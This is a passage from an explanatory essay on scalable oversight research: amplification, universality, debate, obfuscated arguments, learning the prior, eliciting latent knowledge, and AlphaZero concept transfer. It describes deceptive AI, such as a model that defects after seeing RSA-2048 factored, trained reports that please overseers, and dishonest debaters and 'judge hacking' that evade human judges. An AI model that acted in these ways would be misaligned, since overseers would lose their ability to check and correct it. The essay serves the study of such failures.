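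A small version has one statement that is known to be true, one that the market will rise, and one that interest rates will fall. Suppose the context implies that the market always rises when rates fall. If the chance of a rise is *p* and the chance of a rate cut is *q*, the determinant is *q* × (*p* − *q*) × (1 − *p*). These three factors add up to 1, so their product is largest when each is ⅓, which gives *q* = ⅓ and *p* = ⅔.

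| | Known fact | Market rises | Rates fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known fact | 1 | ⅔ | ⅓ |
| Market rises | ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅓ |
| Rates fall | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |

The program outputs ⅔ for the market. A reader can see from the labels that the grid also contains a forecast about interest rates. If the labels were removed, the reader would see a block of numbers that produces good predictions but couldn't tell how, much as with the weights of a neural network.

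Mathematicians can give an argument that such grids should tend to encode accurate beliefs, but Christiano doesn't think the tree can count on finding it. The argument may be much harder to find than the program, and an understandable version may be much longer. Other methods that work may have no clean argument behind them. The tree would have to learn from the program's success what the numbers stand for and whether to believe them.

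Christiano imagines the tree comparing two explanations. The first is that the procedure makes good predictions under a particular set of labels. The second is that the world tends to be in states that large-determinant grids describe under those labels. The second explains both why the grid obeys the rules of probability and why its forecasts come true, so a careful reasoner might find it simpler and accept the rest of the grid. He calls this speculative, and he lacks a formal account of Bayesian reasoning (updating probabilities in the light of evidence) that applies to the case.

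Shah also says it isn't clear to him that the tree can translate the information in a computation into plain English, even if it has found the best computation for the question. The computation may hold it in a coded form. A detailed simulation, for example, could contain everything that determines whether people are happy without containing the word "happy" or anything like it. This doubt applies to the dilemma because a tree that can run the simulation but can't translate it is in the same position as the human transistors.

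The last case is a program that improves itself. *f* designs a new way of reasoning, *g*, and starts using it with little or no testing, so *g* has no record for the tree to examine. Christiano thinks this case is easier than it looks. If the tree already dominates *f*, it knows why *f* expects *g* to work, and it can use that knowledge to examine *g*. Similarly, people can trust an automated mathematician's results without a long record of success, because a proof checker accepts them. Christiano is tentatively optimistic about such cases and much more worried about opaque computations that "just work".

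### Overseeing a distilled model

Informed oversight is the main use of universality. The Arbital entry *Informed oversight* describes a strong agent B that rewards a weaker agent A. B wants actions that score highly on some measure U, and gives A a reward B(*y*) for each action *y*. If B's estimate of U(*y*) is at least as good as any that A could make, A does best by trying its hardest to do what B wants. But B may not know something that A knows, even if B is smarter in general.

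For example, developers might reward a model for writing original stories, and the model might copy one from a library of 10 million books. An overseer with time to check 1,000 books at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the source. A universal overseer would have the model's information about which book it used, so it would detect the copying and could withhold the reward.

Universality gives a short argument for trusting the model's choices. The overseer rewards each action with its own estimate of how good the action is. Suppose it gives 7 to one action and 5 to another, and the model chooses the first. A judge who trusts the overseer more than the model, and more than herself, must also expect the first action to be better, so from her point of view the model has chosen well. Shah finds this application the most convincing. If Hugh and his copies of the model aren't universal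 together, they may reward a model that keeps some of its knowledge out of their reach, which Christiano later called inaccessible information.

The argument assumes that the model keeps choosing whatever the overseer would reward. A model might have learned to behave well only until it sees that someone has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. This never happens during training, so the model behaves perfectly there. Shah notes that universality doesn't settle this case, because it covers what the model knows now, and the model may not in any sense "know" that it will later turn on its users.

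As a remedy, Christiano proposes a second system that looks for situations in which the model would behave unacceptably. It could describe a situation without producing it, for instance as "a world in which the model sees that the number has been factored", so it wouldn't have to factor the number itself. It would need tools for examining the model's workings. Shah became more optimistic after reading the proposal but still expected a guarantee to be difficult, because the search has to find every dangerous situation.

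In *Nuances with ascription universality* (2019), Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, describes a different gap. He imagines a deceptive system that hides its reasoning from its programmers. It would fail the test for universality because its reasoning contains information that its answers leave out. He then imagines replacing the system with a giant table that lists its answer to every input. The table's answers are just as deceptive, but the table does no reasoning, so an inspector who looks only inside it may find no hidden beliefs and call it safe.

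Distillation could produce something like this table. A powerful amplified system might plan something harmful and train a smaller model to give answers that fit the plan, and the smaller model wouldn't contain the planning. Hubinger concludes that overseers must consider the beliefs of the process that created a model as well as the model's own. He thinks this requirement is easy to add to the definition but may be hard to meet in practice, since even perfect tools for reading a finished model might not reveal what shaped it during training.

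Christiano agreed in a reply beneath *Nuances with ascription universality*. He wrote that the table itself is easy to dominate, and that the tree should have to dominate the training process that produced it. This closes the gap in the definition but makes the tree's task larger. For a modern neural network, the tree would have to dominate a training run that may have used trillions of words, rather than a program that answers one question.

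### Using the tree to check itself

Christiano also wants the tree to catch harmful computations inside itself, such as those that memetic selection might produce. His design, filtered HCH, checks every answer. The checker receives the transcript, a record of all the questions and answers that led to the result. It uses filtered HCH first to find the best argument that something in the transcript is wrong, and then to judge whether that argument is good enough to reject the transcript. If it is, the system returns a special symbol instead of an answer.

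The checker treats the helpers' work as suspect, even though the participants trusted it when they produced the answer. Universality is supposed to make this check effective. If a harmful computation inside the tree is trying to corrupt the tree, a universal checker would know whatever that computation knows about why the attempt might work.

The checker can also fail, so the design runs the check three times and takes the majority result. Suppose any computation with the original budget fails with probability ε, and a check needs *k* times that budget. Each check then fails with probability about *k*ε. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three checks fail, and there are three possible pairs, so the probability is about 3*k*²ε².

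If *k* is 10 and ε is 10⁻⁴, each check fails about once in 1,000 times and the majority fails about 3 times in a million, which is about 33 times less often than the original rate of one in 10,000. But if each check needs about 58 times the original budget, the majority fails as often as an unchecked computation, and at 100 times the budget it fails three times as often.

These figures assume that each check fails at random, independently of the other two and of the input. Copies of one person may well share a blind spot. If one failure in a hundred comes from a cause that affects all three checks, the shared failures add 10 in a million to the original 3. If all failures are shared, repeating the check doesn't help, and the majority fails once in 1,000 times, which is worse than having no filter.

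An input that reliably corrupts people is therefore the harder case. Shah believes Christiano hopes that a malicious computation running on top of well-meaning people can occupy only a small part of the tree at first, and that a checker too small to run the malicious computation could detect that part. Shah says he doesn't understand this part of the proposal well and would have liked a concrete example of how such a computation could arise.

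*Universality and the “Filter”* (2021) describes the filter as a way to analyze the risks of powerful AI systems' outputs, and illustrates it with a parable. A trusted social-welfare team, itself a large HCH, proposes turning everyone's skin blue because this scores best on all its measures. A human council approves the plan, with terrible results. In another version, a filter compares the plan with health records and with what people have written about changes to their bodies, and the team stops after treating four people. A commenter asked how this was better than telling human overseers to be careful about things that might go wrong. Any advantage would have to come from the filter's knowledge, since the council was already careful and still missed the danger. But the parable assumes that the filter has this knowledge, and its author concedes that nobody has yet formally defined the filter.

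### From an ideal tree to a real one

Christiano divides the remaining work into two questions. The first is whether a tree would be universal if every search within it were perfect. Under that assumption, the tree is given the best argument or the most relevant expert and only has to present the results properly. Shah gives the example of whether AI will lead to a catastrophe. One agent might study neural networks, another fixed-point theorems, and a third how democratic institutions would respond. A universal tree has to compete with everything these agents justifiably conclude. Perfect search would find the agent with the most important considerations, so the tree would need only about as much computation as that agent.

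The second question is what happens when real models do the searching, and Christiano considers several ways to help them. Developers could train the overseer's assistants together with the model they oversee, so that both share the same weights and the assistants can access whatever the model learns. The overseer could consult examples from the model's training data. Or HCH could use interpretability tools, which are meant to show what a network represents, and relate the network's behaviour to its training data.

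He expects none of these practical versions to be universal unless the ideal version is. Even if HCH itself is universal, he thinks none of them is "plausibly universal without some additional mechanisms". The reply therefore describes the property a tree would need to escape the dilemma, but it doesn't prove that an ideal tree has this property or show how to build a real one that does.

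## Limits that the method's own proponents found

Even if an ideal tree would contain all the knowledge in an opaque computation, developers have to work with real models, which have limited time. Beth Barnes and Christiano learned how much this matters while testing debate, a method closely related to amplification. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had proposed debate for training AI systems on questions too complicated for people to judge directly. Two agents take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

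In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes gave the example of choosing a destination. In debate, two models each propose a destination and criticise the proposals, whereas amplification hands out sub-tasks. The judge of a debate needs to look at only a small part of the reasoning. For example, if the debaters disagree about whether n³ − n is always divisible by 6, they might narrow the dispute to whether one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, which a judge can decide.

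### Debates about physics

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested the method by having people debate physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. The first judges, hired online, often paid too little attention or reasoned badly. Barnes and Christiano then accepted only people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. These judges could follow an argument but were unlikely to already know the answer.

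Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules each time. Some debaters avoided precise answers, so new rules made them state explicit claims. Others used a vague word and later chose whichever meaning suited them. For AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the debater at each statement, so that the opponent can question a copy with no record of what came later. Human debaters can't be copied, so one version uses a teammate who has read the debate only up to that statement.

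None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments that both debaters know or suspect are wrong, although neither can find the faulty step.

### One false step among a million

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the tactic with RSA-2048, the product of two large primes. A quick test shows, without finding the factors, that the number isn't prime, and the honest debater offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, which would mean it has no factor between 2 and its square root. She splits that range in two and claims that neither half contains a factor.

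One of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably identify it could factor the number. If the debaters keep halving the ranges, after 20 rounds there are 1,048,576 of them, and only one contains a factor. Even a judge who could check any single range would almost certainly pick one where the dishonest debater is right. The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test works.

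Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate. An honest debater could probably convince the judge that mistakes in the proof would be easy to find, whereas factors are very hard to find. But Barnes and Christiano could build less obvious versions for all the physics questions they were studying, including ones about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

Their recipe also works in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, the debater picks a statement A that nobody knows to be true or false. She then claims "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first one is. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which claim to attack. The debater can keep splitting each claim in a similar way, and exactly one of the final claims will always be false.

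Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. Two honest physics arguments had around 30 steps each with less than half of either laid out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step. If an argument has 100 essential steps, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 37 per cent chance of being right. A judge therefore can't accept a long argument just because every step she checks looks good.

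A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but an expert may distrust an argument only because her experience with many physics problems makes the approach feel messy, and she may be unable to explain this to a layperson. Barnes also said that nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so the evidence comes mainly from the researchers' own attempts.

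Earlier theory had shown that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with little time can settle any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if they take exponential time. Barnes and Christiano now think that with realistic debaters, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions in a smaller class, MA, roughly those with a proof short enough for a debater to write out in full. This is a serious restriction because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out, even when an AI system can judge a short version of a computation, the version that people can judge may be far too long for the system to produce.

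### Why amplification has the same problem

In amplification, this can happen even if everyone is trying to help. Suppose Hugh splits the question about RSA-2048 into the same 1,048,576 ranges. Each assistant guesses that its range contains no factor, and all but one are right. Hugh combines their answers and wrongly concludes that the number is prime. If developers distil this result, the next assistant learns the mistake. Anyone who inspects a few branches will probably find nothing wrong.

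Barnes explained the general problem in a reply beneath *Debate update*. A decomposition may include questions that the model doesn't know how to answer, and people can't always tell such a decomposition from a good one without unpacking the entire tree. She said she was planning a post about this, but a reader who later looked for it couldn't find it.

The universality reply is weaker for trained assistants. An ideal tree could find a number's factor by searching every range, but a trained assistant has to answer without doing all that work. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate and amplification could verify any answer supported by an argument people could understand step by step, even one too large to write out. They now think people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold despite a few flaws. They believe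 many important decisions have no such argument.

The method's proponents distinguish between knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning and knowledge gained by generalising from data. Debate is designed for the first kind, but a model that has learned from billions of examples may have a lot of the second.

### Facts that people can't reward a model for reporting

Christiano had already described a related limit in June 2020, when he called some of a model's knowledge inaccessible information. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* imagines a world with machine learning but without Newtonian mechanics. People train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts their positions many days later. They can check these predictions against the sky. The model may also have learned something that amounts to a law of gravity, but rewarding good predictions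 doesn't train it to explain that law.

Christiano's main example is a model that predicts what Alice will say, which may require detailed information about what she is thinking to do well. Developers who want the model to tell them whether Alice is happy can reward answers that sound plausible and agree with each other. But a model could score well either by reporting what it has learned about Alice or by predicting which answer will most please the people training it. The second method may be easier to learn because it doesn't require translating the model's internal workings into English. A capable model that uses this method can also pass whatever test people set.

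People could refuse to rely on knowledge they can't check, but this would put them at a disadvantage. Christiano compares them to a company that makes every decision by testing quantities it can easily measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, and it would lose its customers' goodwill and get into trouble with regulators. By contrast, an AI system pursuing some easily checked long-term goal could use everything it knew.

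He concluded that amplification would eventually run into knowledge it never produces, and he doubted that amplification or debate could solve alignment alone. In a reply to a reader, however, he said he hadn't become more pessimistic about amplification but was trying to find its hardest cases, which he expected to be hard for other approaches too.

### From replacing the model to learning a set of notes

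In July 2020, Christiano proposed a solution in *Learning the prior*, in which a person decides what the past implies about the future. Suppose developers have a record of past questions and outcomes and want forecasts for the coming years. If the record is short, they can hire someone to study it and make the forecasts. If there are too many new questions for her, she can answer a random sample, and the developers can train a model to imitate her on the rest.

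Nobody can study a record with billions of entries. Christiano therefore suggests searching for a few pages of notes that would have helped a person predict the recorded outcomes. She judges how plausible the notes are, then takes them as true and says how likely each outcome would be. The search looks for the notes Z with the highest value of

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z).

- Prior(Z) is the probability that the person gives the notes before seeing the record.
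- P(y | x, Z) is the probability she gives to outcome y for case x if the notes are true.
- The sum runs over all the recorded cases. Models learn to imitate her judgements, so she doesn't have to make every one herself.

Barnes explains the idea in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photographs is on snow. An ordinary network might learn that white pixels at the bottom of the picture mean "husky", and would then fail to recognise a husky on grass. A note describing huskies as large, fluffy and similar to wolves fits the labelled photographs equally well, and people find it much more plausible. The search therefore selects this note, and someone who reads it can recognise a husky on grass.

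However, a person's judgement decides between the notes only when the data don't outweigh it. Suppose she thinks the wolf note is 1,000 times as plausible as the snow note, but across 100 photographs the wolf note gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, while the snow note gives it 0.99. The snow note then fits the data better by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. This is more than 1,000, so the search chooses the snow note.

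A few pages of notes can't hold everything a powerful model learns. For superhuman forecasts, Christiano therefore allows the notes, Z, to be as long as a library, or even trillions of words that another model produces piece by piece. People use amplification or debate to work out what this text implies for a particular case, and never read most of it. The original plan relied on human reasoning to build up the system's knowledge. In this version, an automated search finds the knowledge, and people judge whether it is plausible and what follows from it.

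The model that imitates people's answers may be unreliable even if the notes are good. Suppose developers train it on 1,000 answers and then use it for 10,000 more, and each answer has a one in 10,000 chance of being catastrophic. The model has about a 90 per cent chance of producing no catastrophic answers in training, and a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one in use. Christiano accepted a more general version of this objection. His proposal helps people judge which answers are good, but finding rare failures needs another method.

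### When the notes turn into a neural network

Barnes thinks the biggest problem with text is that people may not be able to express some knowledge in it at a reasonable length. They can describe a husky, but it is much less clear how they would write instructions for predicting how a protein folds.

She suggests making Z a neural network with written notes on what its parts do, such as a note that neuron 327 detects dogs' ears. Her example is a blind person who has to label photographs. With text alone, he would need instructions for calculating edges and shapes from individual pixels. With an annotated network, he can run the parts that detect ears, tails and fluffy coats and use their results without needing to understand how they work.

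This works only if the notes are true. A note that calls the snow detector a husky detector fits the labelled photographs perfectly. Barnes hopes people will notice that the detector responds without input from the parts that detect ears, tails or coats, and reject the note as implausible. But she doesn't know what kinds of notes would let people access everything a network has learned, and she calls the method a research proposal rather than an algorithm.

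In later comments on *Learning the prior*, Christiano also moved away from the giant library, partly because of obfuscated arguments. He expected Z to be about the size of the network it had to compete with, and perhaps to look much like the network's weights. People would then have to understand something very similar to the opaque model Z was meant to replace. He said this seemed really hard and might in some sense just restate the original problem.

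The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano was working by December 2021 (Filan, 2021), took up the problem that year under the name "eliciting latent knowledge". The goal is to make a model report what it knows, however it came to know it. The usual example is a model that guards a diamond in a vault. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the model may know that the diamond is gone while the people watching see nothing wrong. During training, a model that reports the truth and one that reports what people would believe give the same answers whenever people can see what happened. Developers need a way to get the first kind even though they can't check its answers in the cases that matter most.

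A comment beneath *notes on learning the prior* suggests that if something like eliciting latent knowledge works, developers could restrict a model to acting on knowledge that people can interpret. That would answer Yudkowsky's worry directly, but it assumes a solution to the problem Christiano set out to solve.

### How much the proponents conceded

Proponents later accepted a large part of the objection. In 2018, Christiano answered worries about knowledge too large for one person by proposing to divide it among many people. By 2020, he accepted that amplification would probably miss some of the knowledge in trained models, because people can't check it or reason their way to it. The tree then falls short, as the dilemma implies. Obfuscated arguments can cause a worse failure, in which the tree gives a wrong answer that looks just like a right one.

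But the new plans don't accept that opaque knowledge must remain outside people's control. A person may be able to use a network's ear detector safely without understanding its arithmetic, if she has good reason to believe the note describing what it does. The proponents looked beyond amplification and debate because this work showed that nobody had a reliable way to check what superhuman reasoning contains. It didn't show that such reasoning always contains concepts people can't learn.

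In a 2023 discussion of OpenAI's alignment plans, Christiano said he thought amplification and debate were unlikely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, and that obfuscated arguments were a big part of the obstacle. However, he saw little sign that such arguments were yet a practical problem for systems only modestly better than people. He still considered decomposition a core part of the leading laboratories' default approach, and mainly regretted having worked on it too early, with GPT-3.

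Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, didn't understand why the problem of obfuscated arguments had changed so many people's minds. He thought there had never been good reason to expect these methods to scale indefinitely, and he didn't expect the problem to be a big obstacle to automating alignment research for a while. Leike was defending a more limited goal than Christiano, who originally wanted a process that stays trustworthy however capable the system becomes.

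### A debate in which one side estimates

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest reply so far to obfuscated arguments. It changes the rules of debate so that the two debaters have different jobs. The prover answers a question and splits the argument for that answer into smaller claims. The estimator only has to give each claim a probability, and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debaters split that claim in the same way, and repeat the process until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

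After each split, the prover gains points if the estimator's new probabilities contradict his earlier one in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they contradict it in the other direction. The final round compares his probability with the person's judgement.

Suppose the prover splits the false claim about RSA-2048 into ten ranges that look equally likely to contain the factor. The estimator gives each range a 90 per cent chance of containing none. If the prover picks a range and says 90 per cent is too low, she has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 0.1 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. To gain on average, she would have to know more than the estimator does about where the factor is.

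The main theorem has two parts. First, an honest prover does well against any estimator, however powerful, if the prover can answer every smaller question and its argument is stable. Second, for every prover, even a dishonest one, some estimator using only moderately more computation can keep the prover's average reward close to what its share of correct answers earns. If developers train the debaters until neither can gain much by changing strategy, with the estimator always adapting to the prover, the prover should answer almost all questions correctly.

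### Why the argument has to be stable

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only limited doubt about its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, even if the errors tend to occur together.

The method's proponents give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. A quarter of these favourable studies, or one-sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each favourable study has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 20 per cent chance of being wrong.

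Stability penalises the estimator for lying. Suppose an honest prover defends a true claim with one split, and ρ is 4. The opening round then counts for 1/16 of a point, the split for 1/4 and the final judgement for a whole point. If the estimator falsely gives the claim a 60 per cent chance, the prover loses 0.4 × 1/16, or 0.025 points. If he then gives honest probabilities for the parts, they contradict his first estimate, and she gains 0.4 × 1/4, or 0.1 points. To avoid a contradiction, he must misstate the probability of at least one part by at least 0.1. She picks that part and gains at least 0.1 points from the final judgement. Either way, she ends up at least 0.075 points ahead.

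If an argument has ten steps and all of them are essential, ρ is 10. The estimator can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be wrong. If the argument is correct, this puts each step's probability only 0.1 too low, but it lowers the conclusion's probability from 100 per cent to zero. He would give the same response to ten ranges that really did hide a factor. The rules can't distinguish a correct but delicate argument from an obfuscated one, so they reject both.

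A mathematical proof usually fails if any step is wrong, so proofs are a poor fit for debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and keeping debate for questions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. They don't yet know which important problems have stable arguments.

### What the theorem leaves out

Stability can greatly reduce the number of debates needed for training. If each claim splits into ten parts and there are six levels of splitting, an argument ends in a million small claims, and a random search would need about a million debates to find one flaw. If ρ is 4, the number is closer to 4⁶, or about 4,000. But the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts per claim. The factor is about a billion for ten parts and a billion billion for 20. Many pieces of evidence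 can make an argument more stable, but putting them all into a single split quickly makes this guarantee useless in practice.

The theorem shows only that a good estimator exists. The proof builds it using the true answers to the questions, which developers don't have, so ordinary training would have to find it some other way. The guarantee covers average performance, not every individual answer. It also assumes the final human judgements are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say future work should address systematic human errors and information that debaters might hide in the smaller claims.

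The dilemma depends most on the assumption that an honest prover can answer every question in a decomposition that ends with human judgements. A model may learn from data to answer a question correctly without being able to produce such a decomposition. The theorem therefore protects people from a prover that hides a false step, but it doesn't solve the separate problem of inaccessible information, where people can't break what the model has learned into steps.

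According to the July 2026 revision of the paper, an earlier version had an error in the main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who have since joined as co-authors found and fixed the error. One reader of the earlier version admired the formal work but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. Another replied that it should, because it removed the danger that dishonest debaters would win and left only the danger that honest ones would lose.

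Experiments haven't settled how much of this carries over to real training. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, earlier debates between language models showed some signs of making judgements more accurate on standard sets of questions. A July 2026 research update on training models through debate games reports more accurate proposals, but also "judge hacking", in which debaters learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

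## How far people can follow superhuman machine reasoning

The dilemma depends on the factual claim that reasoning good enough to outperform people on important tasks will include parts they can't follow. When Yudkowsky and Christiano first argued about this, they had few real cases to examine. Since then, researchers have extracted ideas from a superhuman chess program and tried to teach them to grandmasters, and an AI system has produced hundreds of mathematical papers that people are now struggling to read.

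These cases are relevant to the three situations described earlier: (a) the whole is too large for one person to understand, though people understand each part; (b) people can carry out the steps without knowing what they are for; and (c) the reasoning uses concepts no person could learn.

### How alien the reasoning might be

In 2022, Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI would kill everyone. Some restate his objection to amplification more generally. He wrote that an AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". He thought words capture only the surface of human thought, so a system that merely imitated words would miss most of what makes thinking work. He also argued that people can't vet a truly powerful plan in advance, because they could work out all its effects only if the AI that produced it were much weaker than they are in that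 field.

He compared a superhuman plan to the design of an air conditioner shown to people in the thirteenth century. Even if the design were correct, they wouldn't see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics they don't know. Like Hessian-free optimisation, this example supports (b) better than (c), because people with the same kind of brain later learned the physics.

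Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, called Yudkowsky "wildly overconfident" on this point. He argued that AI systems might learn much of how to think by predicting what people write, even if language captures thought poorly. They might also build most of their scientific knowledge through explicit inquiry that people would recognise as science. And because they are fast and cheap to run, they could transform the world well before they needed to understand much that people don't. An AI system that outperforms people by doing a great deal of ordinary reasoning very quickly would be a case of (a).

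Christiano also rejected the argument about vetting. In nearly every area of research and development, he wrote, verification is "much, much easier than generation".

In a footnote to the same post, Christiano also concedes that human-style science, even when machines do it, may be much less efficient than using training to find opaque models of the world. In that case, AI systems might inevitably understand things that people don't, even while trying to help. He adds that most known methods for training models on questions people can't answer seem to reach only the questions people could answer with far more computing power. Amplification aims for roughly that level, which he says doesn't always seem good enough.

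### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It alternates search and training as AlphaGo Zero does, which Christiano offered as a model of amplification. Its network is therefore a good place to look for concepts that emerge from repeated distillation.

Many of AlphaZero's concepts are familiar to humans. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found strong correspondences between human chess concepts and what the network represents, and these appeared during training without anyone supplying the concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts in the network that humans don't already know.

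For each chess position, AlphaZero's network computes long lists of numbers, one of them with 16,384 entries. AlphaZero's search also produces a line of play that it rates highest and other lines that it rates lower. Schut and colleagues searched for a weighted sum of the numbers that is higher all along the top-rated line than along the others, while keeping the total size of the weights as small as possible.

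Suppose a tiny network used only three numbers. Two successive positions on the preferred line give (0.8, 0.1, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.6, 0.4), and the matching positions on a worse line give (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.6). Only the first number is higher on the preferred line both times, so the method could put all the weight on it. Those weights are the "concept", and they identify something the preferred line has more of, but nobody yet knows what it is.

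Many candidates found this way are useless, because they describe well-known ideas or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each candidate could be taught to another network. They collected positions that illustrated the candidate and chose an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student. This was the latest saved copy that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of those positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on others. Students taught this way improved faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

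This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. A second filter compared AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters and kept only concepts that AlphaZero's games captured better. It removed 27.1 per cent of what was left. At these rates, 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates survive both filters.

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

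In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further forward, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly pointless detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the defence of Black's king. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

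All four players improved. Their scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Of the 13 concepts, they did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Eight gains and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles give a standard error of at least 0.3 on the usual formula, so the gain is real but less certain than the reported error suggests. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and the lessons may simply have encouraged players to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues compared the student networks with a group trained on random positions, but they describe no similar comparison for the players. They call the result a proof of concept.

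The study still counts against the strongest version of (c), in which a superhuman system's new concepts are generally beyond human understanding. Some of AlphaZero's best ideas were new to world champions, who apparently learned to use them from a handful of examples. But the study's method made this outcome more likely. It could find only concepts that a simple weighted sum can express, and its filters kept only those that another network could learn from examples. If AlphaZero has an idea that nobody can teach, the study would probably have missed or discarded it. The 97.6 per cent isn't an estimate of how common such ideas are, since many of the rejected candidates weren't useful concepts at all.

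It is also unclear how well anyone understood what the players had learned. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. The grandmasters could explain individual moves, such as how a queen move protected a pawn and prepared a later attack, so they weren't just carrying out steps they didn't understand. Yet part of what they gained may resemble the translator's feel for French, which she can use but can't explain. An overseer with such a skill could recognise a strong move without being able to say why the program had chosen it.

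The post *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero* connects the study to eliciting latent knowledge. Chess is an easy place to start because the rules define winning, so a better player can't have learned a hidden aim that winning wouldn't satisfy. But if researchers recovered a concept from a model that designs medicines, they still wouldn't know whether the model was using it to benefit patients.

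### Checking a proof without understanding it

Following an argument usually means both confirming that it is right and understanding why it works. In mathematics, a proof assistant can confirm that an argument is right even if no one understands why it works.

Lean, one of the most widely used proof assistants, is a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. Every proof must reduce to basic steps, and a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and theorems it has already accepted. If even one step in a million is wrong, the kernel rejects the proof. An obfuscated argument therefore can't succeed in Lean as it can in a debate, because the kernel checks every step and nobody has to guess which one is faulty.

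Hugh's proof that n³ − n is always divisible by 6 uses three neighbouring whole numbers and shows why the claim is true. Another proof relies on the fact that only the remainder of n after division by 6 matters, and tries all six possibilities. These give 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, which are all multiples of 6. Lean accepts both proofs, and the second is just as conclusive, but someone who checks it learns little about why the claim is true. A proof with six million cases would be equally conclusive, though nobody would read it.

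People still have to understand what the theorem claims. For example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one in Lean gives zero, so 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3. Somebody who overlooked this could state a different theorem from the one she intended, and Lean would correctly verify the wrong theorem. But reading a statement and its definitions is usually much less work than reading the proof.

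### Hundreds of proofs to read

AI systems have now produced enough mathematics to test this distinction. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of its Astra model (*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). According to the company's account, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people worked with the model to turn its arguments into papers, and the model then formalised them. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems the model had failed to solve.

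Experts who read the nearly 250 pages told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent mathematical papers without properly citing them. This was embarrassing for OpenAI, which had said that nobody had made progress on the problems for at least a decade. But the experts could recognise where the ideas came from, which is mildly reassuring for the dilemma. Work that combines known ideas faster or more persistently than people do belongs under (a).

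On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a much larger collection, 722 papers in 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model produced them after OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the release includes Lean versions of many proofs but not all, and that OpenAI acknowledges the others could contain mistakes.

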